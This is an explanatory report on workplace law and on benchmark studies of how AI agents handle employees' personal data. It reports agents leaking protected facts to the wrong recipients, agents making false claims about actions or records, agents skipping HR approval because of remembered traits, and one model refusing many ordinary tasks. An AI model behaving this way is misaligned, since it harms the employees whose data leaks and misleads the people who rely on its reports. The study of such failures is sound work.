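The EU's AI Act covers all workplaces but has a narrower ban. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or typing rhythm. Mara's employer may not use AI to analyse her voice in a video call for signs of frustration, but the Act does not stop it from looking for signs of frustration or exhaustion in the wording of her emails and chats.

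The AI Act also classes most systems for recruitment, promotion, dismissal and the evaluation of staff as high-risk. Employers that use them will have to arrange human oversight, keep logs and ensure that any input data they control is relevant to the system's purpose. The relevance requirement could restrict what information an agent uses to shortlist candidates. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them. They will now apply to employment systems from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

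### The ADA's separate medical file

An employer sometimes needs a medical fact for one decision and must keep it out of another. The ADA handles this by separating the people who know the fact from the people who only need to act on it. Suppose Mara has depression and asks HR for a later start on some days:

1. HR may ask for medical evidence, because her condition isn't obvious. It may ask only for what it needs to decide on her request, not for her complete medical record.
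2. HR keeps the evidence on separate forms in a separate medical file, and must treat it as a confidential medical record.
3. Someone with access to that file works out what change to her job she needs.
4. HR may tell her manager about necessary restrictions on her work and necessary accommodations. The manager learns that she will start at ten on Tuesdays, but not that she has depression.
5. Nobody may use the medical information for a purpose inconsistent with the ADA, such as dropping her from a shortlist because of her illness.

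Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the only other people the employer may tell are first aid and safety staff, if the condition might require emergency treatment, and officials investigating compliance.

These rules apply whether or not the file is on paper, and they fit workplace agents fairly well. An agent handling Mara's request could read the medical file and send her manager only the new start time. An agent with HR's full permissions that also advises on promotion is a harder case, because it would have access to medical files while giving that advice. The EEOC staff lawyers had a similar worry about keeping employees' personal and occupational health information in one electronic record. If anyone with access could view everything in it, they wrote, there was "a real possibility" of breaking the ADA, GINA or both.

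Whether the law protects the burnout chats is uncertain. In another letter, the EEOC says employers must keep medical information confidential even when employees volunteer it. But some federal courts have protected only what an employer learned through a medical inquiry or examination, and nobody asked Mara about burnout. She would have a stronger case if the assistant were part of a voluntary health programme, because employers may generally receive medical information from such programmes only in aggregate form that is not reasonably likely to identify anyone. A general office assistant probably doesn't qualify as one, even if staff sometimes use it that way.

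Even with separate files, a manager who learns that Mara will start at ten on Tuesdays may suspect an illness, or may decide that a team lead has to be there at eight.

### Facts an employer must consider

German law requires employers to use some personal facts when they choose whom to make redundant. Section 1(3) of the Protection Against Dismissal Act (KSchG) lists four: length of service, age, obligations to support dependants, and severe disability. If the employer ignores them or gives them too little weight, the dismissal is unlawful even when the job cuts are necessary. In a 2010 case, the Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) upheld a ruling against a dismissal because the selection was faulty, without deciding whether the company had needed to cut the job.

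The employer first identifies employees with comparable jobs, then weighs the four facts for each. It may leave people out of the comparison if it has a legitimate business interest in keeping them, for example because of their skills.

The statute sets no point scale, but employers often create one, sometimes with the works council. In the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *2 AZR 42/10* (December 2011), an employer and its works council had agreed to give one point for each of the first ten years of service and two for each year after. They also divided the workforce into age groups and made the selection within each group.

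Suppose Mara's employer has to cut one of three comparable support analysts. It scores length of service by that rule and adds one point for each year of age, eight for each dependent child and ten for a severe disability. The employees and the weights for age, children and disability are invented.

| Employee | Service | Age | Dependent children | Severe disability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
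| Mara | 6 years: 6 | 38 | One: 8 | No: 0 | 52 |
| Jonas | 8 years: 8 | 41 | None: 0 | No: 0 | 49 |
| Leila | 12 years: 14 | 34 | None: 0 | Yes: 10 | 58 |

Jonas has the fewest points, so he loses his job. If the agent had no information about Mara's son, her total would fall to 44 and she would lose her job instead. She would also lose it if the employer gave only four points for a child, which would leave her with 48, so the choice of weights can matter as much as the choice of facts.

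German courts allow employers some latitude, and Mara would probably struggle to overturn a dismissal over a few points. They intervene when the imbalance is larger. In *2 AZR 164/14* (2015), the Bundesarbeitsgericht held that three extra years of service could not outweigh three dependants when the parent had already worked there for six years. The facts also need interpreting. Older age normally counts in a worker's favour because it makes finding a new job harder, but in *2 AZR 67/16* (2017) the same court held that someone already entitled to a standard old-age pension needs much less protection because of age.

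The agent needs the number of Mara's dependants, which she or the payroll department can supply. None of this gives it a reason to open her calendar, because the four criteria include neither her son's hospital visits nor her late starts.

France has similar criteria. Under Article L1233-5 of its Labour Code, an employer making redundancies considers family responsibilities (especially those of single parents), length of service, the difficulty that disabled or older workers would have in finding another job, and professional qualities. A collective agreement can set different criteria. Otherwise, the employer must consider all four but may give one more weight. So in France, Mara's work results would count alongside her responsibility for her son.

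UK law has no such list for misconduct, but it gives employers a strong reason to find out why someone was late. Under section 98(4) of the Employment Rights Act 1996, a tribunal decides whether an employer acted reasonably in treating its reason as sufficient for dismissal. Under the official code of practice from Acas, the public body that advises on workplace disputes, employers should establish the facts and let employees put their case before any decision. Acas also advises employers to consider special circumstances that might justify a milder penalty. An employer that dismissed Mara on the attendance figures alone would probably lose at the tribunal.

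This protection covers dismissal rather than a first warning, although an unfair warning may matter if the employer later relies on it. Most employees currently need two years' service to claim unfair dismissal, but this is due to fall to six months on 1 January 2027.

An accommodation is a change to work or rules that an employer must consider because of a worker's disability or similar need. The duty to consider one exists in the US, the UK and the EU, and it often makes relevant a medical fact that the employer would otherwise have to ignore. The duty mainly concerns future work. Under EEOC guidance, an employer need not withdraw discipline for earlier misconduct when the employee later reveals a disability. If Mara disclosed depression only after her sixth late start, her US employer would have to discuss a later start time with her, but the ADA would not normally require it to cancel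 the warning.

Employers usually have a duty to accommodate a disability only if they know about it, and giving an AI agent wide access could change what they know. In the UK, the duty can also arise if the employer could reasonably be expected to know. An employee might argue that an employer whose agent searches everyone's messages should have noticed a clear description of a disability.

A California court took a narrower view in a case against Target described by the National Law Review. It held that a supervisor who was aware of an employee's behaviour did not thereby know of his bipolar disorder. An employer counts as knowing about a mental disability if it receives medical documentation of treatment, or if the symptoms it observes can only mean a disability. The court was unwilling to assume that every supervisor could diagnose mental illness. It is unclear how this reasoning applies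 to a language model, which may detect symptoms that a supervisor would miss and may also wrongly identify others.

The duty can also cover parents. In *Bervidi* (C-38/24), an Italian station worker wanted fixed morning shifts to care for her severely disabled child. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in September 2025 that an employer must make reasonable accommodation for an employee in that position unless the burden is disproportionate. The ADA forbids discrimination against someone because of a relative's disability but does not require accommodation for it. An EU employer may therefore have to change Mara's hours because of her son when the ADA would not require a US employer to.

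### Facts that stand in for protected traits

An agent can avoid using any forbidden fact and still discriminate. For example, it might know nothing about anyone's family but give lower scores to employees who start work at irregular times in the morning. If those employees are disproportionately women caring for children, women will score lower on average.

US lawyers call it disparate impact when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group, whatever the employer intended. Suppose an agent shortlists 12 of 40 men and 12 of 60 women. The women's rate, 20%, is two thirds of the men's 30%. Under a long-standing US rule of thumb, a ratio below four fifths is a warning sign. The employer can still defend the practice if it is related to the job and necessary for the business, but may lose if a less discriminatory method would have worked as well. But GINA allows no disparate impact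 claims, so a practice that happens to disadvantage people with sick relatives does not violate it.

Since 1 January 2026, Illinois's HB 3773 has made it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group in decisions such as hiring, promotion, discipline and discharge. Employers must also tell workers that they use AI for these purposes. The only proxy the law names is zip codes, which employers may not use as a stand-in for protected classes, but the general ban is based on effects, so it can apply to other proxies too. Illinois has also protected "family responsibilities" since 2025, so an employer whose agent marked down parents for irregular mornings could break the law even if this affected men and women equally.

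The California Civil Rights Council's rules on automated employment decisions took effect on 1 October 2025. They forbid employers to use an automated system or selection criterion that discriminates on a protected basis. That includes a criterion that acts as a proxy, which the Council defines as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one. A court may consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and recent the tests were, and what it did about the results. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years.

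Under the California rules, ranking applicants by schedule may also discriminate because of religion, disability or a medical condition. Removing the word "hospital" is therefore not enough to make a scheduling agent's note, "limited morning availability until June", safe to use.

The main US lawsuit over such tools is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's recruiting tools and all of them rejected him, often immediately or in the middle of the night, HR Dive reports. He and others allege discrimination based on race, age, sex and disability. In July 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the case against Workday continue, although Workday only supplies software, finding that Mobley had adequately alleged that the company fell within the legal definition of an employer.

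A later ruling is closer to Mara's situation. Jill Hughes, who has asthma and has survived cancer, alleges that screening tools can infer illness from signs such as medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery. On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin allowed her disability claim to proceed. The judge rejected Workday's objection that an earlier order did not permit these new allegations (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). The ruling lets Hughes try to prove discrimination by proxy, but it doesn't establish that Workday's tools discriminate. Workday says they consider only job qualifications.

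The court must next decide whether the applicants can sue as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up that group and to reject proposed nationwide classes for the other claims, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that no evidence shows its AI scored most of those who joined. It also points out that applicants reported the same outcomes from 112 employers that had switched on the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not. The comparison weakens the applicants' case, but it relies on their own accounts of being rejected or hearing nothing, so it can't isolate the effect of the software. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

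Workers may increasingly have to bring such cases themselves. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, and the EEOC's guidance on adverse impact from AI was deleted, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. The order did not remove the right to sue, and it does not bind the civil rights agencies of Illinois or California.

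### Mara's five facts in Germany and California

Assume that Mara has worked for six years at a private company with 200 employees and that her son's illness counts as a disability in both places. The table covers the warning and the shortlist.

| Fact | Germany | California |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance and work records | May count, except for time when she had a right to be off | May count, except for time when she had a right to be off |
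| Son's hospital visits | May excuse her; must not count against her on the shortlist | May excuse her; must not count against her on the shortlist |
| Burnout chats | Probably off limits without a specific legal ground | Off limits as a reason to reject her if they reveal a disability; otherwise less clear |
| Medical certificate | Excuses the mornings it covers | Excuses the mornings it covers if she took protected sick leave; belongs in the medical file |
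| Post about union organising | Must not count | Must not count |

Attendance is the simplest fact. A warning about lateness matters more in Germany than in California because a German employer normally has to give one before dismissing someone for repeated lateness. In Germany, Mara can also demand that her employer remove an unjustified warning from her file. An at-will employer in California could dismiss her without a warning, provided its reason wasn't unlawful.

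Both places give parents some right to time off for a sick child. California also forbids attendance policies that count protected sick leave, which covers a child's treatment, towards discipline. But Mara would normally have to tell her employer that she needed the time. If she said nothing and the agent found the hospital entry months later, the employer could excuse her but might not have to.

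On the shortlist, different laws in Germany and California give the hospital visits similar protection. The Court of Justice held in *Coleman* (2008) that treating an employee worse because of her child's disability is direct discrimination, and German equality law has to follow that ruling. In California, the ADA and the state's civil rights law protect people associated with someone who has a disability. GINA adds a duty of confidentiality if the entry names the illness. An agent that included the diagnosis in a note to Mara's manager could break that duty even if the note recommended excusing her.

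The burnout chats show the largest difference. In Germany, they probably count as health data, and none of the GDPR's justifications for using such data seems to cover a shortlist. German safety law requires employers to assess psychological strain at work, but they can assess a whole job without reading one person's chats.

In California, Mara's legal protection depends largely on whether her burnout amounts to a mental disability. The state's definition is broader than the ADA's because a condition need only limit a major life activity, not substantially limit it. If she has a disability and her employer learns that she needs an accommodation, it may have to start a discussion with her even though she never asked for an accommodation. If she is merely exhausted, discrimination law does little for her. Her best argument would then be that California's consumer privacy law, if it covers her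 employer, requires any use of personal data to be reasonably necessary and proportionate.

A German sick note states how long the employee is unfit for work but not the diagnosis, so the employer has less information to misuse. Mara breaches no duty by missing work on a morning her note covers. A medical certificate submitted in California may contain more detail, which is one reason for the separate file.

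After more than six weeks of sickness within a year, however, a German employer must offer the employee a discussion about how to prevent further absence, which the employee may decline. The employer may eventually dismiss the employee because of illness if the outlook is bad enough and the absences seriously harm the business. The certificate can therefore protect Mara from the warning and, with many others like it, later contribute to her dismissal.

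Neither employer may count the union post against Mara. Germany's constitution makes measures against joining or forming a union unlawful, and the National Labor Relations Act covers her in California. The two jurisdictions differ on whether the agent may read the post. A California employer may generally look at a public post, although systematically monitoring union activity can itself be illegal. In Germany, the employer would usually need a specific justification before its agent collected the post, because the post may reveal union membership.

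## How often agents disclose personal information they should withhold

The ADA's separate medical file protects Mara only if whoever reads it tells her manager the new start time but not her diagnosis. An employer that gives this job to an agent relies on it to judge what the recipient of each message should learn. If agents can't do that, the case for giving them wide access is much weaker. Researchers have tested this ability mainly by giving agents invented tasks and checking which facts end up in their messages.

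### The CI-Work scenarios

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) presents 125 workplace scenarios based on contextual integrity. All but one of the researchers work at Microsoft. In each scenario, an employee asks an agent to send someone a message, such as feedback on a programmer's recent work. The agent searches the employee's emails, chats, calendar and other files, and finds two kinds of entry that it must tell apart itself. Essential entries contain information the recipient needs. Sensitive entries are about the same topic, but sharing them with this recipient would break a privacy norm.

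A standard scenario has four entries of each kind, which makes 1,000 in total. About 16% of the sensitive entries are HR records, such as pay details or disciplinary actions. Others include legal and financial records, office gossip, and private messages about family or health.

The messages go in five directions, with 25 scenarios for each: upward to a superior, downward to staff, laterally to a peer, diagonally to another part of the organisation, and externally, for example to a client. People wrote 25 of the scenarios, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro helped generate the other 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then wrote the entries, simulated the email and chat systems during the test, and judged which entries each final message disclosed.

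### Leakage, violation and conveyance

Fu and colleagues score each message in three ways:

- Leakage is the share of the sensitive entries that the message discloses.
- Violation is 1 if the message discloses any sensitive entry, and 0 if it discloses none.
- Conveyance is the share of the essential entries that the message includes.

Suppose Mara's manager asks an agent to tell the head of support how the team will cover its early shifts. The essential entries are that Mara starts at ten on Tuesdays, that Jonas will cover for her, that the arrangement ends in June, and that nobody needs overtime. The sensitive entries are her son's hospital visits, her burnout, her medical certificate and her post about union organising. The agent might write any of these messages:

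| Message | Essential entries included | Sensitive entries disclosed | Leakage | Violation | Conveyance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 (the hospital visits) | 25% | 1 | 100% |
| B | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0% | 0 | 50% |
| C | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 1 | 100% |

An agent that wrote all three messages would have an average leakage rate of 42%, a violation rate of 67% and a conveyance rate of 83%. The violation rate counts A and C equally, although C is far worse. It is still useful in Mara's case because she may lose the promotion over a single disclosed fact. Conveyance must also be measured because an agent could avoid every leak by sending an empty message. Message B is harmless to Mara, but the head of support may not learn from it who is covering for her.

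### What CI-Work found

Fu and colleagues tested nine models. These are the results for six of them, averaged over the five directions:

| Model | Leakage | Violation | Conveyance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | 15.8% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4o | 8.8% | 21.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.1% | 25.9% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5 | 11.2% | 27.8% | 93.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 14.6% | 31.1% | 96.2% |
| Grok-3 | 26.7% | 50.9% | 95.0% |

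Of the nine models, DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest violation rate and Grok-3 the highest, though the paper's list of tested models has Grok-4 in place of Grok-3. DeepSeek-R1 also left out almost half of what recipients needed, so its low rate may be due more to sharing little information than to good judgment about what to withhold. GPT-5 disclosed something sensitive in more than a quarter of its messages, and those messages revealed an average of about 1.6 of the four sensitive entries.

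Across models and directions, higher conveyance was moderately correlated with higher leakage (0.40) and more violations (0.39), but some results did not fit this pattern. In messages to outsiders, GPT-4.1 included 99% of the essential entries with a violation rate of 8%, while Grok-3 included 98% with a violation rate of 46%. At least in some settings, then, an agent can include nearly all the essential information and still have a low violation rate.

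Averaged over the nine models, the violation rate was highest for messages to superiors, at about 40%, compared with about 36% for lateral messages, 30% for diagonal, 23% for external and 21% for downward. Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that models can roughly distinguish levels of hierarchy and the company's boundaries but can't reliably match particular facts to particular roles. The high rate for upward messages matters a lot to Mara because recommendations about staff often go to someone more senior.

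As the numbers of essential and sensitive entries each rose from one to twelve, GPT-5 leaked a smaller share of the sensitive entries but was more likely to leak at least one. It also conveyed less of the essential information. The likelihood of a leak rose partly because each extra sensitive entry is another opportunity for one, but a real mailbox holds far more than twelve sensitive messages.

The phrasing of a request also affects how much agents disclose. When the user asked GPT-5 to be thorough and concrete, leakage and violations rose substantially. When the user listed relevant sources without filtering out the sensitive ones, the violation rate nearly doubled. In one example of this stronger pressure, the user tells the agent to mention that the recipient's promotion may be delayed, so the result partly measures obedience. The effect of asking for thoroughness is more worrying, because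 a manager could easily ask for it without meaning to reveal anything.

Using more capable models did not stop the leaks. Among three sizes of GPT-4.1, the larger ones conveyed more information but also leaked more. Giving GPT-5 more time to reason reduced its violations only slightly.

### Memories that build up over time

CI-Work tests one message at a time, but an assistant with agent memory may write hundreds of messages for the same person. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) gave models the stored memories of ten invented people, averaging 147 facts each. The models then wrote messages for about 46 tasks per person, such as applying for a loan or describing symptoms to a hospital. A fact could be necessary to share for one task and inappropriate for another. In a typical task, about seven facts were necessary to share and 84 were inappropriate.

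Their violation measure is the share of a person's facts that the model reveals at least once in a task where it should have withheld them. For GPT-5, this share was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40. The share reached 25.1% when GPT-5 did every task five times, because the same request produced different leaks on different attempts. Among the eight models in the main comparison, the share after five attempts ranged from 14.8% for GPT-4o to 69.1% for Qwen-3 32B. GPT-4o again conveyed the fewest necessary facts, at 44%.

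Small risks add up for Mara too. Suppose her assistant has a 2% chance of mentioning her burnout in each message where it doesn't belong. A test of one such message has a 98% chance of showing no problem, but if the chance is independent each time, the assistant has about a 55% chance (1 − 0.98⁴⁰) of mentioning the burnout at least once in 40 messages.

Models often identified the right subject but gave too much detail. In one case, a message telling an HR benefits coordinator about a change in someone's life included the court case number for his divorce. The coordinator may well need to know about the divorce but is unlikely to need the case number. A filter that blocks whole topics would not fix this, because it would also remove the information the coordinator needs.

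Mireshghallah and colleagues also added more inappropriate facts to GPT-5's memory while keeping the number of necessary ones constant. Violations rose steadily, and the model shared no more of the necessary facts. If workplace agents behave similarly, storing Mara's chats "just in case" makes inappropriate disclosures more likely, even in tasks unrelated to those chats.

### Agents that use several applications

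Agents that move between applications can carry information from one into another. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) introduces AgentCIBench, 117 scenarios set in a workspace with six applications, including a calendar, a messenger and a to-do list. The requests are ordinary and sometimes vague. For example, when asked to send a colleague the remaining items on a to-do list, Claude Opus 4.7 sent all twelve, including reminders about a vet and a dry-cleaner.

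Of the 15 agents tested, 12 leaked personal information in more than half of the scenarios, and the average leak rate was 67.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% of scenarios and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3%, although both usually included everything the task required. An employer therefore can't tell how often an agent leaks from how well it completes tasks. Refusals can also make an agent's leak rate misleadingly low. GPT-5.4 leaked in only 18.8% of all scenarios, but it refused 41.9% of them and leaked in 32.4% of those it attempted.

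In most of these tests, the agents read the applications' contents as text. Goel and Gurevych also had two of the most careful models operate the applications themselves. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 6 of the 14 runs in which it produced an output, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 8 of 10. In one run, Sonnet put confidential HR information about three employees into a status update for their manager's peer. There were few runs, but they are not evidence that agents are more careful in live software.

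Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on AgentCIScope, which has 936 tasks across 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. They combined eight models with four agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools. They counted a task as a leak if the agent disclosed at least one protected fact to someone who should not have it. Leak rates ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code framework to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's framework. GPT-6 Astra leaked in 36.9% or 45.0% of tasks, depending on the framework. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks in a different framework, so an employer needs to test the whole product and not just the model. Repeating each task five times raised the rates by 4 to 19 percentage points.

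The agents protected obviously sensitive data better than everyday details. On average, they leaked 17.1% of credit card details and 29.4% of US social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. They were also relatively careful with medical records. They leaked what they had read in the calendar more often than what they had read in any other application. So Mara's medical certificate may be safer than the calendar entry about her son, even though both reveal something about a person's health.

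In one AgentCIScope task, a recruiting coordinator asks an agent to update an engineering manager on several candidates. The agent, running GPT-6 Astra, finds a note about one candidate's misdemeanour from 2017 and includes it in the email. The manager was entitled to a summary of qualifications and hiring status but not to the background check. However, the instruction encouraged the disclosure, because the coordinator asked for the original wording of anything that affected a candidate's standing. A human assistant might also have thought this included the note.

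A smaller study supports the Spanish data protection authority's warning about tool calls. In *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), agents copied protected information into tool calls in 60 of 120 sessions. In those 60 sessions, they copied an average of 3.25 of the profile's four fields.

### Results for the newest models

Models did much better in some more recent tests. In *DEPUTYBENCH* (November 2026), a test of workplace agents, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 all had safety scores between 0.915 and 1. These scores measure "contextual safety" rather than leakage rates, so they don't show that the newest models have stopped leaking. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 0.989 on DEPUTYBENCH but leaked in more than a third of the AgentCIScope tasks. Since the model is the same, the difference must come largely from the tasks and how the researchers scored them.

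*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) reports worse results. Across 19 current models and 41 tasks, some involving HR records, 40% of the runs that produced an answer contained a violation. But that figure covers many kinds of misconduct, most commonly false claims about an action or a record. A false statement in Mara's file could harm her as much as a leak.

### Facts about other people

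IDP-Bench tests whether models identify "secondary subjects", such as Mara's son in her calendar entry. Hussain and colleagues asked eight open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families about 97 scenarios, such as sharing a group photo or a contact list. Six of the eight recognised more than 90% of the time that the information belonged to several people. The models were worse at naming the other people affected, and only the largest Llama model scored clearly above 74%.

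Five of the eight models also scored below 77% when asked whether sharing the information was appropriate, although the two largest Qwen models scored above 90%. The correct answer was "no" in every scenario, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored 100%. The test therefore can't show whether a model would let Mara's manager use the hospital dates to plan her shifts. It also asks models for their opinion instead of having them send a message, and the models tested are several generations old.

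### Groups of agents

Companies may soon have many agents writing to each other, and one agent's leak could encourage others to leak. In "Got a Secret?", Priyanshu and colleagues ran 2,533 agents on their simulated social network for 25 simulated days, using three versions of GPT-5. Each agent worked for an invented person and had that person's private profile. About 12.8% of replies leaked personal information when the previous reply had, compared with 1.6% when it had not.

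Imitation could explain this eightfold difference, but so could the topic. More than 16% of posts in a community for introductions leaked personal information, compared with less than 2% in some technical communities. Two agents may therefore leak in a row because the conversation invited personal details. In a separate test, Priyanshu and colleagues placed single agents in a fixed copy of the network, in most cases with added posts that made disclosure look normal. Telling the agents to keep private information to themselves cut the number of leaking posts from 2,296 to 482 for GPT-5, but only from 2,624 to 2,102 for GPT-4o.

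A social network is a poor model of an HR department because HR agents have narrower tasks and fewer reasons to chat. Still, if a scheduling agent writes the reason for Mara's absence in a shared log, the next agent to use the log may well repeat it.

### Invented scenarios and AI judges

All these tests use invented people, so none measures how often agents leak in real offices. Some researchers also deliberately chose hard tasks. Goel and Gurevych searched automatically for scenarios in which other agents leaked, and Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol had leaked. A 94% leakage rate on such tasks doesn't mean that an employer's agent would leak in 94% of its messages. Goel and Gurevych recommend using their figures to rank agents, not to predict what will happen in practice.

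AI models also supplied most of the labels and scores. For CI-Work, three office workers checked a sample of 25 scenarios. They agreed with the labels "essential" and "sensitive" for 82.5% to 95% of entries, and with each other for 81% to 88.5%, so the labels seem about as reliable as the workers' own judgments. The AI judge and the majority of the workers disagreed in 43 cases about whether a message had used a sensitive entry. In 38 of those cases, the judge had missed a use that the workers had identified, so CI-Work's leakage rates are probably a little too low. Priyanshu and colleagues, by contrast, describe their figures as an upper bound.

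Human checks of 50 AgentCIScope tasks agreed with 94.3% of the labels for protected facts and 92% of the AI judge's verdicts. CIMemories has less support because its labels came from GPT-5, which was also one of the models tested. For this reason, *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which used CIMemories to evaluate newly trained models, treats the CIMemories results as supporting evidence, not precise measurements.

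Another limitation is that the tests leave out hard cases. In CI-Work, a model rewrote entries that it could not clearly classify. CIMemories and AgentCIScope kept a fact only if three simulated people, with strict, moderate and relaxed attitudes to privacy, agreed on whether to share it. This makes the scoring fairer and the failures more serious, because the agents leaked facts that even the relaxed person would have withheld. But a good score wouldn't show that an agent can handle disputed facts. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a report on Mara's lateness should mention her son's hospital visits, so these tests would probably have left that question out.

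### Using a fact without revealing it

An agent could pass almost all of these tests and still treat Mara unfairly, because a fact can influence a decision without being disclosed. If the agent ranked her below Jonas because of the burnout chats but told the head of support only that Jonas was the stronger candidate, its leakage and violation scores would both be zero.

*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this. It examines whether models that remember a user's preferences apply or suppress them appropriately when writing to other people. But a user's preferences for her own messages are very different from facts about an employee whom someone else is judging.

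## Whether personal facts change decisions, and whether hiding them helps

Researchers have often tested whether personal facts change a model's decisions, mostly by changing one detail of a job application and comparing the results. Some have also removed details to see whether that protects candidates, as the task-limited position assumes.

### How to measure influence

The influence of a fact is the rate of adverse decisions with the fact minus the rate without it, when everything else stays the same:

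influence = P(adverse decision with the fact) − P(adverse decision without it)

The effect of a personal fact has to be measured as a difference between rates because a language model may decide the same case differently from one run to the next. In an invented example, Mara's employer runs each decision 100 times with the hospital visits in her calendar and 100 times with ordinary team meetings in their place.

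| Adverse decision | With the hospital visits | Without them | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent recommends a warning | 35% | 80% | −45 points |
| The agent leaves Mara off the shortlist | 58% | 40% | +18 points |

The same entries protect her in one decision and hurt her in the other. With 100 runs on each side, chance could produce a difference of up to about 14 points, so the effect on the shortlist is probably real. The employer would need many hundreds of runs per side to detect an effect of five points.

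Whether a fact helps or hurts someone does not show whether it should have influenced the decision. For example, if all of Mara's hospital visits were in the afternoon, an agent that spared her a warning because of them would be making a mistake in her favour. A fact can also properly count against someone. At Andon Market, the disciplinary history made Luna's recommendation harsher, but it belonged in the file.

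To judge whether a personal fact influenced a decision properly, the employer has to know why it made a difference. *PopResume* (2026) proposes a way to do this for résumé screening, by separating group differences that come from job-relevant qualifications, which the law may permit, from those that come from stand-ins for a protected trait. An employer can't tell from Mara's hospital visits how well she leads a team, so the 18 points are hard to justify.

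An average can also hide an influence. If the visits made the agent more lenient with mothers and harsher with fathers, the two effects could cancel out, and the employer would measure an average effect of roughly zero.

The design of a test can also affect its result. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) asked nine open models to choose between two copies of a résumé, one of which had an extra section about the candidate's interests and community work. When the models had to pick one, they tended to pick the longer copy, whatever the extra section revealed about the candidate's background. They also strongly favoured whichever copy came first. So the test of Mara's calendar should replace the hospital visits with something ordinary instead of leaving a gap.

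Forcing the models to choose had an even larger effect on the apparent bias. In one comparison, candidates from minority backgrounds seemed to be chosen at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates, far below the four-fifths warning level in US law. When Chen and Xiao allowed ties, seven of the nine models called at least 94% of the pairs a tie, and the gap disappeared. An employer with one vacancy can still let the agent report a tie and have a person decide.

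### What an agent remembers from other tasks

An agent's memory can affect people who have never used the agent. In *From Personalization to Prejudice*, Gharat, Agrawal and Patro (2026) built a recruitment agent that remembers whom each recruiter has shortlisted. They used a public collection of professional biographies and divided 10,000 job postings among 1,000 simulated recruiters. For each request, the agent retrieved 20 biographies, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ranked them, given the recruiter's past choices.

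They then measured how much attention men and women would get, giving more weight to places near the top of the list. In one version, the agent always retrieved ten men and ten women. Men got 58% of the attention when the recruiter's memory favoured men, and 40% when it favoured women. In another part, the agent wrote its own search instructions from the recruiter's request and memory, and 60.5% of these instructions mentioned a gender preference.

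The two groups of recruiters aren't fully comparable, because those who had chosen men were probably hiring for different occupations from those who had chosen women. Even a search without memory gave men 83% of the attention for recruiters who had chosen men and 61% for those who had chosen women. The memories were also about the recruiters' habits, not the candidates' private lives, so the experiment doesn't show what an agent would do with Mara's chats. It does show that an agent's memory of past choices could also hurt her. If her company's recent team leads were all men without children, an agent that remembers them may look for someone similar.

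*Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether memories about a user affect answers to unrelated tasks. The researchers gave six models truthful memories through three memory systems and a personal agent called OpenClaw. The results depended heavily on the model. In 200 tasks, memories from an unrelated part of the user's life improperly affected 71% to 81% of answers from Qwen-3-8B, a small model, compared with 19% to 26% from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and at most 2% from GPT-5.1.

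GPT-5.1 did worse when it had to operate tools. Zhang and colleagues used 105 tasks in which a remembered trait, such as impatience, could change a setting that should depend only on the job, like whether the agent keeps a log or waits for approval. GPT-5.1 failed in 28.6% of these tasks without memory and in 37.1% to 48.6% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in 22.9% without memory and in 77.1% to 91.4% with it. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because the paper's text gives an average failure rate of 5.1% without memory, but its results for individual models without memory are all above 20%.

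None of these tasks was a personnel decision, but the same failure could easily affect one. An agent that remembers how much Mara's manager hates delays might skip getting HR's approval for a warning.

Memory may also change how an agent interprets what someone writes. *The Personalization Trap* reports that several high-performing models interpreted identical emotional situations differently depending on the user profile in memory, and were more accurate when the profile described a socially advantaged person. If this carries over to the workplace, an agent could take a message about exhaustion as a sign of a serious problem when one analyst sends it and as a passing complaint when another sends the same message.

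### Private details in hiring tests

An employee's chats with an assistant can reveal opinions as well as troubles. For *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026), Mao, Guo and colleagues rewrote the opening paragraphs of 566 real résumés so that the same candidate trusted AI, was sceptical of it, used it without taking sides, or didn't mention it. Seven models then compared the versions in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders.

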